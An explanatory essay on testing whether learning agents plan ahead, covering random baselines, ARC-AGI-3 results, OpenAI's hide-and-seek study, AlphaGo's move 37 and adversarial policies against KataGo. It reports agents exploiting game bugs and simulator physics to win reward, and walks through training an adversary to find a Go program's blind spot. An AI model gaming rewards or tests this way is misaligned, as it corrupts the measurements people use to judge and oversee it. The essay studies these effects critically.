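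- With random network distillation, a second network f̂ learns to copy the outputs of a fixed network f with random weights. The agent earns ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², which is small for familiar states, where the copy has had practice.

An agent rewarded for prediction error may watch a noisy television forever, since it can't predict the next frame of random static. Random network distillation is less prone to this well-known flaw, because the network it copies always gives the same output for the same state.

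The novelty-seeking baseline tests whether an agent could discover the behaviour by exploring, without any reward from the task. If such an agent digs tunnels, tunnelling doesn't require anticipating points. But the agent might still look ahead to unfamiliar screens, so this baseline doesn't rule out every kind of foresight.

### Finding a trick and choosing it

Suppose an agent has four actions and a trick requires six particular actions in a row. A random attempt succeeds with probability 1/4⁶, or 1 in 4,096. By the formula used earlier for clips, the chance that at least one of 10,000 random attempts succeeds is about 91%. Agents often train for millions of steps, so they may get far more attempts. Training can then reinforce a chance success until the agent performs the trick every time.

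Longer tricks are harder to find by luck. An agent acting at random has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of producing a particular sequence of twelve actions, and only a 0.06% chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts. But if the first six actions earn a reward, the agent can learn them first and then search for the other six, which cuts the average number of random attempts needed from 16.8 million to about 8,200. A novelty bonus can have the same effect if the first six actions lead somewhere unfamiliar. A long sequence is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked it out, unless researchers know that nothing rewarded the steps along the way.

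The number of attempts a random baseline should get depends on what researchers want to know. They should give it as many attempts as the trained agent had during all of training if they want to know whether an agent could have found the trick by luck. To test whether the trained agent performs the trick more often than chance, they should run both for the same number of test episodes.

Neither comparison shows whether the trained agent now chooses the trick by foresight. Researchers have to test the finished agent to find that out, for example by changing what the trick leads to.

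### What undirected agents had achieved by 2020

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended. Agents using learned visual features still scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games.

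Curiosity worked well in several games, including Breakout. According to the researchers, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks unfamiliar screens therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks. Tunnels might well increase novelty too, because a ball behind the wall changes the pattern quickly, but the study measured only scores, not whether the agent dug tunnels.

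This success depends partly on game design. Designers tend to reward progress with new scenery, so agents that seek novelty often earn points without aiming for them. Novelty-seeking works less well when unfamiliar states have nothing to do with winning. The hide-and-seek researchers also ran novelty-seeking agents, in a world with no new scenery to unlock.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, used random search to train simulated robots to walk or run. Their policies were linear, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's current measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. These policies matched or beat much more complicated methods on standard benchmarks. A weighted sum of current measurements can't store a sequence of future steps, so a competent gait is not evidence of planning. But the search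 still used the task's reward, and its results varied widely across 100 random seeds.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew 10,000 small networks at random for each of several classic control tasks and recorded their scores without gradually improving any of them. Some could balance a pole on a moving cart, a task that researchers had often used to demonstrate learning. The distribution of scores is useful for assessing claims about such tasks, because if one random network in a hundred succeeds, a method that tries thousands should succeed too.

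*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that accidentally found a bug in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. The researchers hadn't known about the bug. They trained the agent with a simple evolution strategy, which repeatedly added random noise to a network's weights, ran the altered networks and averaged the weights of the best ones. The agent finished the first level and then hopped around in an apparently random way. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink and awarded points continuously, nearly a million by the time limit.

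The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, so the agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. A video of one successful game would still have made it look like an expert at exploiting the game.

Another Q\*bert agent jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind. The enemy followed it over the edge, and the agent lost a life but earned enough points to gain a new one, then did it again. The evolution strategy compared only total scores, so we can conclude from the training only that networks which did this scored well. The agent might have been responding to a nearby enemy at the edge without representing the extra life, even though the jump looks like a planned sacrifice.

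### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Random play has also been a serious competitor to language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

The foundation released a preview in 2025 with three public and three private games, each with eight to ten levels. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, compared three kinds of agent with a limit of about 4,000 actions per game:

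| Agent | Private levels solved | Public levels solved | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | 6 | 3 | Median of 5 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1) that writes code to play | 5 | Not reported | 1 |
| Graph-based exploration | 10 | 9 | Median of 5 |

The language-model agent solved one level fewer than random play, but that difference, between a single run and a median of five, is too small to rank them. Rudakov and colleagues took the agent's result from its official evaluation and did not rerun the agent because of the cost. The totals also depend heavily on one game, which accounts for seven of the ten private levels that graph-based exploration solved.

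The graph-based agent has no neural network and doesn't learn from rewards. It records every screen it has seen and the actions it has tried on each. If the current screen offers untried actions of high enough priority, the agent picks one of them at random. Otherwise, it follows the shortest known route to a screen that does. With a time limit of eight hours instead of a limit of 4,000 actions, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels.

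This agent computes a route before taking it, so it does plan. But it plans routes to actions it hasn't tried and never represents the winning position, so it wins when one of those actions happens to complete the level. A viewer who saw it walk directly to a distant button and win could easily think it had foreseen the win.

Rudakov and colleagues also found that their random agent solved at least seven public levels, up from three, when it clicked on connected patches of colour instead of arbitrary cells. Most of the full method's advantage on those games therefore came from limiting clicks to these patches. A trained agent that beats uniformly random clicking may have learned only to click on objects.

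The two best entries in the preview competition also relied on exploration. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a graph of the screens it had seen. The foundation describes both as attempts to win by chance by exploring as much as possible.

### Making luck expensive

For the full benchmark, the foundation used random play to check the games before accepting them. In one test, a game passed only if a million steps of random actions won no level after the first. Another test built a graph of a level's possible states to calculate or bound the chance that random play would win, and the limit for acceptance was a chance of 1 in 10,000.

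First levels can be much easier, because they serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts on average, so a random player has an even chance of winning at least once within about 246 attempts. The foundation accepts that luck may sometimes be enough to win a tutorial level.

The scoring reduces the value of such wins. For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

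where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the median for people who completed the level. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people would get 1%. The foundation normally stops an agent after five times the human number, at which point a win is worth only 4%. Later levels also count for more, in proportion to their number. In a game with six levels, an agent that won only the first level, just before the cut-off, would score about 0.2% for the game.

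*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that trivial strategies can win all 25 public games. Ten can supposedly be won with a single blind action, and eight by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. Another five take one action once a language model has seen what it does. The last two take at least 30 presses of one key and a varied series of actions.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The foundation says that each game has at least six levels, so a single action shouldn't be enough to win a game. Liew also found that in 18 of the games, a click with missing coordinates crashes the software, which then reports a win. In one of the games supposedly won with a single click, the software logged an error just before each win. In ls20, the player has to change the shape of a key and take it to a door, so it's hard to see how pressing the same arrow 129 times could win. Liew's scores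 also imply that each solved game was worth 1.15², or about 132%, but the official score for a game can't exceed 100%.

The random baseline also casts doubt on the claim that ten games were won with one blind action. Liew's random agent took 200 actions in each of the 25 games and won none, when it should probably have won a few if the claim were true. The penalty for inefficiency doesn't explain its score of zero, because the penalty only reduces the score for a win. The baseline was run only once, with one seed.

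Another of Liew's baselines skipped a language-model agent's exploration phase to test what happens without exploration. The agent's planning module would not act without a hypothesis from that phase, so the agent took no actions and scored zero. A version with a larger model did act and solved one of five games. Researchers should therefore check that a baseline can play before they count its failures.

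A safer conclusion is that scores on the public games are weak evidence of exploration or foresight. The foundation agrees, though for different reasons. The public games are deliberately easier than the private ones, and anyone can prepare for them. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players, much as the Brute replayed its best sequences in Atari.

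### Directed and undirected exploration

Random play is wasteful because it keeps testing things whose results are already known. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, measured what an agent gains by choosing its experiments. Their system uses a language model to write a Python program that predicts what each action will do, then searches that program for a way to win. It also keeps a record of what happened when it applied each action to each type of object in a given context, and gives every combination a priority:

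1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of observations)

An untried combination gets a priority of 1. One that has produced the same outcome in all nine tries gets 0.1, and one that has produced two different outcomes in two tries gets about 0.67. The agent therefore favours combinations it hasn't tried and those whose outcomes it can't yet explain.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, the system scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them. Without the record of outcomes, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. Courtis and colleagues then looked more closely at the nine games in which the two versions had cleared different numbers of levels:

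| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 60 | 27 |
| Distinct effects discovered | 920 | 449 |
| Share of discovered effects in the model | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences | 6.0% | 14.4% |

Both versions could model nearly everything they saw, so Courtis and colleagues attribute the unguided version's lower score to its gathering evidence less well. This is plausible, but the number of effects each version found is poor support for it, because later levels introduce new rules and an agent that gets further has more to discover. Per completed level, the guided version found about 15 effects and the unguided one about 17. The repeated action sequences are better evidence, as are individual games. In g50t, the unguided version never got past the first level, and a third of its action sequences were repeats.

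Courtis and colleagues also tried exploring with occasional random actions. They concluded that these actions provided too little useful evidence and often disrupted a plan when the agent already knew enough to win.

The paper reports that OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5%, but that figure seems to come from the harder semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score on the public games as 4.9%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100%, so OPINE-World's is not the best public result.

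### Where frontier models stand

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider's adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. The figures for GPT-6 Astra below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

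| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. Smaller systems have improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight model that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor. The agent has no learned exploration policy. It tests hypotheses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and records which hypotheses it has confirmed or ruled out.

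With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which luck can't explain. The foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing AI from people even after models could solve the games. It says brute-force methods still need many more actions, but a frontier model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

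### Matching a baseline and beating one

The GPT-4.1 agent's failure to beat random play in 2025 is a reason to reject its wins as evidence of foresight, but it doesn't show that the agent had none. A level that random play can solve doesn't demand foresight, and an agent that has foresight may gain little from it there.

An agent that fails a level random play can't solve may still have foresight but lack something else it needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history. The ARC Prize Foundation found an even larger difference with Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without added software and 97.1% with software that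 other researchers had built around it. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the software.

Beating the baselines is only a first step towards showing foresight. The private games are new to the model, which rules out memorised solutions but not general habits learned from similar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's notes are more direct evidence. In one game, the model listed moves in order before making them, such as extending one mechanism, retracting a second and then shortening the first. When the foundation let the model run code, the model wrote maze solvers and other search programs, so in that set-up the model and its tools together were clearly planning.

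A written plan could still be a by-product of a choice the model makes in some other way. This is easy to test in the standard set-up, because the model carries only its notes from one turn to the next. Researchers could replace a plan in the notes with a different one that also wins, and see which plan the model follows. They could run a similar test on Frieder's agent by moving a rule from its confirmed list to its rejected list. If the agent chooses its actions by predicting their results, it should stop relying on that rule or test it again.

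## Hide-and-seek: the controls that were run and those left out

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study produced no written plans, so researchers cannot swap in a different plan and check whether the agents follow it. The only evidence available is their behaviour. Hiders barricade themselves in and remove the ramps that seekers could use to climb over. Seekers respond by riding boxes to the barricades.

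*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) includes more controls than most studies of this kind. But most of them test how agents learn their strategies, or what else the trained networks can be used for. Few help explain why a trained agent locks a ramp or climbs onto a box.

### The game and its six stages

Two teams play in a simulated arena with fixed walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can move, drag nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if the seekers can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Each episode starts with a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and neither team receives any reward. Agents get no reward for touching objects, but they are penalized for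 going too far outside the play area.

The agents learned by playing against each other, and their strategies changed in six stages:

1. Seekers chase and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders build forts out of boxes and walls.
3. After another 75 million, seekers push ramps up to the forts and climb in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders put the ramps out of reach during the preparation phase, usually by locking them far from the fort.
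5. At about 380 million episodes in total, seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort.
6. Hiders lock all the spare boxes before they build.

Surfing is possible because the software moves an agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not it is touching the ground. A person who stands on a crate and tries to drag it forwards pushes it backwards just as hard with their feet, so the crate stays where it is. A simulated agent doesn't push the box backwards when it moves, so if it grabs the box it is standing on, it can move as usual and take the box with it.

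*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, classes surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. Surfing seems closer to an unintended use of a rule that the designers had chosen. A better example of a bug is that hiders could push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle and send it through the wall and out of the game. In an early version with no boundaries, hiders had grabbed a wall and run away behind it endlessly.

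The researchers describe the agents' behaviour as intentional. In the paper, hiders "intentionally" change their environment, and in a passage from OpenAI's post, which Dharna and colleagues quote, seekers bring a box to a ramp "in order to jump on top of the box". According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers did not expect box surfing. But this shows only that they hadn't thought of it, and a seeker could have discovered it by accident.

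Training on the return can reinforce an act whose benefit comes later, as it did for Lind's simulated apes. This may explain ramp defence without foresight, although the behaviour looks even more like foresight because hiders earn nothing during the preparation phase and the ramp becomes dangerous only later. According to OpenAI's post on the study, the critic, which estimated the return during training, could use information about agents and objects that were out of sight. The critic chooses no actions and the finished agent can play without it, so at least some of the evaluation of a locked ramp took place outside the part of the system that acts.

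### How the agents found their tricks

Baker and colleagues plot three training runs, which is too few to establish how reliably the procedure produces surfers. To track the stages, they measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how often agents locked them. For example, when the ramp starts moving more during the preparation phase, the hiders have probably begun to defend against it. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that such measures can be ambiguous, since distance doesn't show direction. They are especially poor at detecting surfing, because dragging a box across the floor moves it as far as riding it does.

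The stages support the claim that training selected these behaviours for their effects. The hiders' reward falls when seekers learn to use ramps and recovers when hiders learn to remove the ramps, as we'd expect if each team adapted to the other's success.

An appendix reports runs that varied how much the rooms and starting positions differed between episodes. Agents went through all six stages with the most variety, four with less, and only two with the least. Training with small batches of experience also held the agents back. According to OpenAI's post, agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes never developed ramp defence in the episodes allowed.

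The effect of variety is what we would expect if agents find new tricks by luck, because more arrangements offer more chances for a box to be next to a ramp at the right moment. About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and surfing. If a seeker accidentally got onto a loose box and slid into view of a hider only once in ten million episodes, this would still have happened about 27 times.

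In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022), one of whom worked on the original study, enlarged a simpler "quadrant" version of the game from 6 to 9 metres. They expected this to make new skills harder to find, because agents discover by chance that moving an object in a certain way helps them, and this happens less often in a larger space. They then trained a second program, a "teacher", to choose where the boxes and the ramp started, and rewarded it more for layouts in which the agents' predictions were poor or inconsistent.

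They trained agents with at least eight seeds in each condition:

| How the starting layout was chosen | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher seeks layouts where an imitator's actions differ from the agent's | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher seeks layouts where two estimates of the return disagree | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher seeks layouts where the estimated return is most wrong | 100% | 100% |

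With random layouts, ramp defence appeared in only a quarter of the runs. At that rate, all three runs of the original game would have reached it only about 1.6% of the time. The original arena was probably more favourable, but the results show how much the share of successful runs depends on where the objects start. They also make it harder to believe that agents in the original study worked out ramp defence by reasoning about ramps.

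### The novelty seekers

An agent that isn't rewarded for hiding or seeking might also learn to surf. Baker and colleagues trained agents to seek novelty in the same simulated physics, some with visit counts and some with random network distillation. The simplest of several visit-count versions counted only the positions of the boxes, so the agent was rewarded for pushing them to new places. The fullest version counted everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes.

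The researchers compared hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for reaching novel states, measuring how far the agents and boxes moved. OpenAI's post reports that the novelty seekers interacted less meaningfully with objects as the counts used to measure novelty covered more information about the environment. It says they moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

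This is reasonable evidence that competition leads to behaviour that people find easier to interpret, which was the point of the comparison. But it doesn't show whether a novelty seeker ever surfs, because an agent that rode a box across the arena would add to both movement totals, as would one that pushed a box and then walked off. The starting conditions also differed, since the novelty seekers in this comparison began within a quarter of the play area, which would affect how far they and the boxes travelled.

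Baker and colleagues trained more novelty seekers as a comparison for their transfer tests, but for four of the five tests they removed the ramps from the training world. Agents climb onto boxes using ramps, so these novelty seekers had no chance to learn to surf.

A baseline for surfing would need ramps, the same starting positions as the main game and as many episodes as the seekers had. Researchers could use the simulator's records to automatically count a ride whenever an agent holds a box while off the floor and travels at least two metres with it. If agents trained to seek novelty often rode boxes, researchers would have to test whether the game's seekers steer towards hidden opponents more often than undirected riders would reach them by chance.

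### Transfer tests and changed games

For the transfer tests, Baker and colleagues took networks that had learned hide-and-seek, novelty-trained networks and untrained networks, and trained them all on five new tasks.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear to the left or right and report how many went each way | Worse than novelty training |
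| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Modest lead |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in a set order | Modest lead |
| Blueprint construction | Move boxes to marked places | Modest lead |
| Shelter construction | Enclose an object with boxes | No lead |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in a game that rewards building shelters. OpenAI's post concludes that the agents had the skill but couldn't use it in other contexts without a lot more training. It suggests that the networks had learned skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt.

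Baker and colleagues also tested networks from different stages of hide-and-seek. The networks' scores on the manipulation tests were unrelated to their stage, and networks from the first stage, when agents only run and chase, did best at counting. So general ability with objects didn't grow steadily across the six stages.

These mixed results should not lower our estimate of the agents' foresight by much. An agent could anticipate what seekers do with ramps and still be bad at counting boxes. The tests also train the network further, so a good score on sequential locking might reflect what the agent learned during the test. The results are stronger evidence against the broader claim that agents which build forts must understand boxes and walls in a way they can apply elsewhere.

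In another appendix, the trained agents play games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met in training. This is a useful check on whether they had memorised particular arrangements. However, a hider with a habit of locking every ramp in sight would also lock the extra ramps, so it could succeed in these games without expecting a seeker to climb one.

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) used a different game and changed one condition at a time to find out what causes each strategy. Its researchers trained agents from scratch with a slower hider, a faster hider, or an extra reward for staying out of sight. Such experiments can show that training with a slow hider produces a different strategy, but not whether an already trained hider takes its own speed into account.

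### Has anyone reproduced box surfing?

Several groups have trained agents on the game again, but none of their papers seems to report surfing. In *SRL* (2023), Mei, Fu and colleagues used the original settings to test a system for large-scale training. Their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's had, and also did so in an arena twice the size. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues trained agents to the same stage in the quadrant version. They halved the experience needed by often restarting games from situations in which the agents were still learning quickly.

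Both papers treat ramp defence as the fourth and last stage, so they provide good evidence for the earlier stages but none for or against surfing. Yi Wu co-wrote both papers and the original study, and Kanitscheider co-wrote *AutoDIME* and the original study. There is therefore little evidence from entirely separate teams, though this overlap doesn't make the results less sound.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023), by a separate team, changed the game too much to serve as a check on the original result. The team let their agents fly and left out the ramps, which a flying seeker doesn't need. They also rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows, and started training on easier levels. Their agents learned to chase and to build forts. They report that fort building took 2.3 million steps instead of the original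 25 million, but the original figure counts episodes, each of which contains many steps, so the two can't be compared directly.

The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses pretrained AI models. One hider and one seeker see the arena through a simulated camera and act by writing short Python programs. After every five-game round, each side reviews its failures and writes down lessons for the next. Hiders had built a shelter with panels by round 4, and seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, or within 50 games. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

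These agents write out a series of movements before making them, which comes close to planning by definition. But the evidence is a single recorded run with selected examples and no rates. The agents' notes were empty at the start, but the model had already learned what ramps are for, and its training text may have included descriptions of the 2019 study. As the researchers point out, the two sets of agents faced different problems, so 50 games against 100 million episodes isn't a fair comparison of how fast they learn. We also can't infer from the new agents' programs how the old ones chose their actions.

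### What the original study left out

Three controls are missing from both the main text and the appendices of the 2019 paper.

Baker and colleagues don't report how often a trained seeker surfs. It might surf in most episodes with a loose box and a locked ramp, or in only one in fifty. The change in the hiders' behaviour at the sixth stage suggests that surfing was common enough to reduce their reward, but this evidence is indirect, and no one has published a figure since.

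The agents also never faced opponents from outside their training, whereas the Capture the Flag agents played against people. A hider whose fort keeps out the seekers it trained with might still lose to a person who waits by the one gap it always leaves open.

The most serious omission for foresight is a test that removes the benefit of a preparatory act to see whether agents stop performing it. Surfing may not suit such a test, because seekers meet many badly built forts during training. If researchers left one side of the fort open and the seeker walked in instead of fetching a box, it may simply have learned one habit for open forts and another for closed ones.

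Ramp defence in the quadrant version is a cleaner test. The arena has a room in one corner with one or two doorways. The boxes start inside the room, and the ramp can start anywhere. Hiders that have learned ramp defence drag the ramp into the room and block the doorways before the seekers can move. Taking the ramp is worthwhile only because the boxes can close the room, since seekers wouldn't need a ramp if they could walk in.

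Researchers would therefore leave the trained agents unchanged and compare their behaviour in three rooms. The first is ordinary. The second is missing a stretch of wall, leaving a gap too wide for the boxes and ramp to fill. The third has the same gap, but a solid wall just behind it forms a shallow recess, so the hiders can still shut themselves in. This third room would show how much an unfamiliar room alone disrupts the hiders' behaviour.

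Before looking at what the hiders do, the researchers should check that the gap really removes the benefit. For each room, they can calculate

D = R_none − R_seekers

where R_none is the hiders' average reward when there is no ramp in the game, and R_seekers is their average reward when there is a ramp that only the seekers can move. D is what it costs the hiders to let the seekers have the ramp. It should be well above zero in the ordinary room and the recessed one, and close to zero in the room with the gap.

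The measure of behaviour is the share of episodes in which the ramp is inside the room when the preparation phase ends:

| Explanation | Ordinary room | Room with a gap | Room with a recess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of fetching the ramp | High | High | High |
| Confusion in unfamiliar rooms | High | Low | Low |
| Foresight of seekers climbing in | High | Low | High |

In training, the hiders could always close the room, so they never had the chance to learn that the ramp isn't worth fetching when the room can't be closed. If they left the ramp alone only in the room with the gap, a learned habit would be a poor explanation. If they fetched it in every room, they would resemble Langosco and colleagues' agents, which collected keys they had no use for. The hiders would have to start where they can sense the gap. Researchers should also watch some games, because a hider might fetch the ramp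 to hide behind it.

The test would take little effort. OpenAI's public archive contains the game's code, which anyone can edit, and several trained agents, including one for the quadrant version. If that agent defends against ramps in ordinary rooms, researchers could run all three conditions without new training, although the result would apply to only one training run.

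## Move 37 and the opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers have to infer from behaviour whether the hide-and-seek agents look ahead, but the Go program AlphaGo is known to do so because DeepMind's engineers built in a search that simulates possible continuations before each move. People disagree about how far its understanding of the game extends. Admirers cite a brilliant move it played in 2016, while sceptics cite a blunder that later, stronger programs make repeatedly.

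### The move that nobody expected

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move of the second game, counting both players' moves, was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than convention recommends. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," and explained that he had thought of it as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move.

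Google's post about the match gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The number came from AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that had learned from millions of expert moves to predict what a strong player would do next.

This figure measures how unusual the move was rather than how good it was. No expert would consider most of the legal moves in a Go position, so a player choosing at random would often make moves just as improbable. Google gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat.

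The commentators' surprise also reflects how people learn Go. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, points out that players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", and that AlphaGo has successfully played along the second line. A move can look profound partly because teachers have always advised against it. AlphaGo itself began by imitating human experts, although a professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture describes its decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play".

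### What the search did

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps many thousands of times:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree, choosing a promising move for each player in turn.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Evaluate that position with a second network, the value network, which predicts the winner, and with a quick simulated game played to the end.
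4. Use the result to update the estimates for every move on the path.

AlphaGo then plays the move that the search has visited most. In step 1, it chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result so far of simulations through that move, P(a) is the probability from the policy network, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores.

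Because of the second term, the search can choose a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose c is 5 and the search has made 100,000 visits. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 50,000 visits gets a bonus of about 0.016, while the unlikely move, still unvisited, gets about 0.16. The search will therefore try the unlikely move unless the likely one's average result is clearly better. If the positions that follow look good, the unlikely move's Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

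So AlphaGo chose move 37 because of the results it predicted, even though it estimated that an expert would be unlikely to play it. That is much better evidence of foresight than a tunnel in Breakout, but it doesn't show how much the choice depended on look-ahead. The value network rates positions based on training on millions of games, much as the Breakout program uses learned estimates of future return. AlphaGo might have followed the consequences of move 37 many moves ahead, or the value network might have rated the position highly as soon as the stone was on the board. A network can play Go well without look-ahead. Halina reports that the policy network, playing without search, won 85% of its games against an advanced amateur program.

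Researchers could separate these possibilities by restoring the position and letting the program search one move deep, then three, then ten, to see at what depth it prefers move 37. They should also repeat the test with separately trained networks. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues informally that another training run on the same human games might never have explored such moves in self-play, and so might never have learned their value.

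### Is it insight?

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. One definition of insight in that field is "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". Some ravens, for example, get food hanging from a long string at the first attempt by repeatedly pulling up a length and standing on it. Psychologists commonly explain such feats by saying that the animal simulates a course of action before trying it, and that it has a general understanding of properties such as weight and rigidity, which it can apply in unfamiliar situations.

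Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first capacity. Its search tries out moves without committing to them, rejects those that turn out badly, and explores beyond what the policy network recommends. But she thinks it lacks the second, because its model of the world covers only the standard game on a 19 × 19 board. Unlike people, it can't adapt to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for holding all four corners. She concludes that AlphaGo doesn't have the kind of insight animals have, although it did transform how people think about Go, which is itself a form of creativity.

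Both halves of this argument can be challenged. One could object to the first that AlphaGo's simulations are themselves trial and error on an internal board with rules supplied by engineers, but this seems too strict, since an animal that imagines pulling a string is also trying something out internally. A better objection is that the definition excludes solutions learned from past practice, and AlphaGo had practised on millions of games. Psychologists would want to know how much of move 37 the networks had already learned before the game.

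Whether a Go program can adapt to changed rules depends on what information it receives. AlphaGo's failure at Tibetan Go is partly due to its having no input that could represent the bonus for corners. KataGo, a later and stronger program, trains on several board sizes and takes the scoring rules as an input. This makes it more flexible within Go but doesn't give it knowledge it could use outside the game.

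Dean largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". A simple program can still have foresight, even if that is a fair description of the code. Tests need to check whether AlphaGo correctly represents the consequences of its moves, and ordinary opponents turned out to be bad at finding positions where such programs fail to do so.

### Training an opponent to find the weak spot

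In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go programs normally improve by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, using only the adversary's side of the games. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to simulate its opponent's replies during tree search. The adversary uses the victim's network for those replies, so it can look for moves that are bad against a good player but work against this one.

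A new network would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, they moved it to stronger versions, and then to ones that searched more.

The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this by changing when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo, and it found a more interesting weakness. Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

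KataGo's search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it evaluates before a move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. The new adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting.

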